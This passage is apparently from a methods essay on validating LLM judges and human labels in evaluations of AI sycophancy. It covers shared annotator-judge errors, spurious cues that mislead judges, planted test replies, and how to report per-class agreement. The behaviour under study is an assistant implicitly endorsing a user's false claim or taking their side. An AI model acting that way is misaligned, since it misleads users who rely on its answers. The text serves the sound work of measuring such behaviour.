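In several of these validations, including the refusal study and *Code Red!*, the people who wrote the definitions also supplied the human labels, which makes shared errors more likely. Moore and colleagues also did three rounds of reviewing their disagreements with the model and revising the codebook. This is a sensible way to fix a vague definition, but it draws the people and the model toward the same reading, so their later agreement can't show whether outsiders would share it.

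Comparisons on ordinary stance data have the same weakness. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, GPT-4o and the annotators judged each author from the same three tweets. If those tweets don't reflect what the author thinks, the model and the annotators will make the same mistake.

Judges also make mistakes that people don't. Cheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o sometimes labelled advice as emotionally validating because it contained the words "be empathetic". Claude Haiku 5.5's false alarms on harmless comments with many uses of "you" are similar. People seldom repeat a slip from one conversation to the next, but a judge can repeat an error like this across hundreds of thousands of conversations. More data won't average the error out, and the error will distort any comparison between groups of texts if the misleading feature is more common in one group than in another.

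An evaluator can look for both kinds of error by including replies whose stance is known in advance. They could write pairs of replies to the same user, one that implicitly accepts a false claim and one that corrects it, and mix them in with the real ones. If the annotators and the judge both miss the implicit endorsements, they share an error that would not show up in their agreement rate. The stance in these written replies may be more obvious than in real ones, so a good result is only mildly reassuring.

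### What an evaluator should report

An evaluation should state the target of the stance, because "sycophancy" can mean agreeing with a claim, siding with the user in a quarrel or comforting them. For Ben's question, the target might be his claim that closing a street requires a referendum. Separate labels would then record whether the AI sympathizes with him and whether it helps him object to the closure.

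It should also describe what the annotators saw, including how many earlier messages they read, whether they knew which model wrote the answer, and whether they saw the judge's label first. If the judge saw more of the conversation than the annotators did, some of the labels counted as its errors may be correct.

Evaluators should report agreement separately for each class, with the number of items in each. Suppose a second annotator with the same error rates labels the 1,000 replies. The two agree on 90% of them, but when one flags a reply as an endorsement, the other flags it only 28% of the time, compared with 95% agreement when one leaves a reply unflagged. If the sample contains extra flagged replies, evaluators should disclose this and give figures weighted back to the flagged replies' natural frequency.

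The disputed items are the most useful thing to publish, but evaluators often drop them. In this example, both annotators flag about 19 replies and only one flags another 97. An evaluator can score the monitor twice, and the perfect monitor's recall is 87% when only the 19 count as endorsements and 17% when all 116 do. Because this gap is so wide, any money left for labelling should go to the 97 disputed replies.
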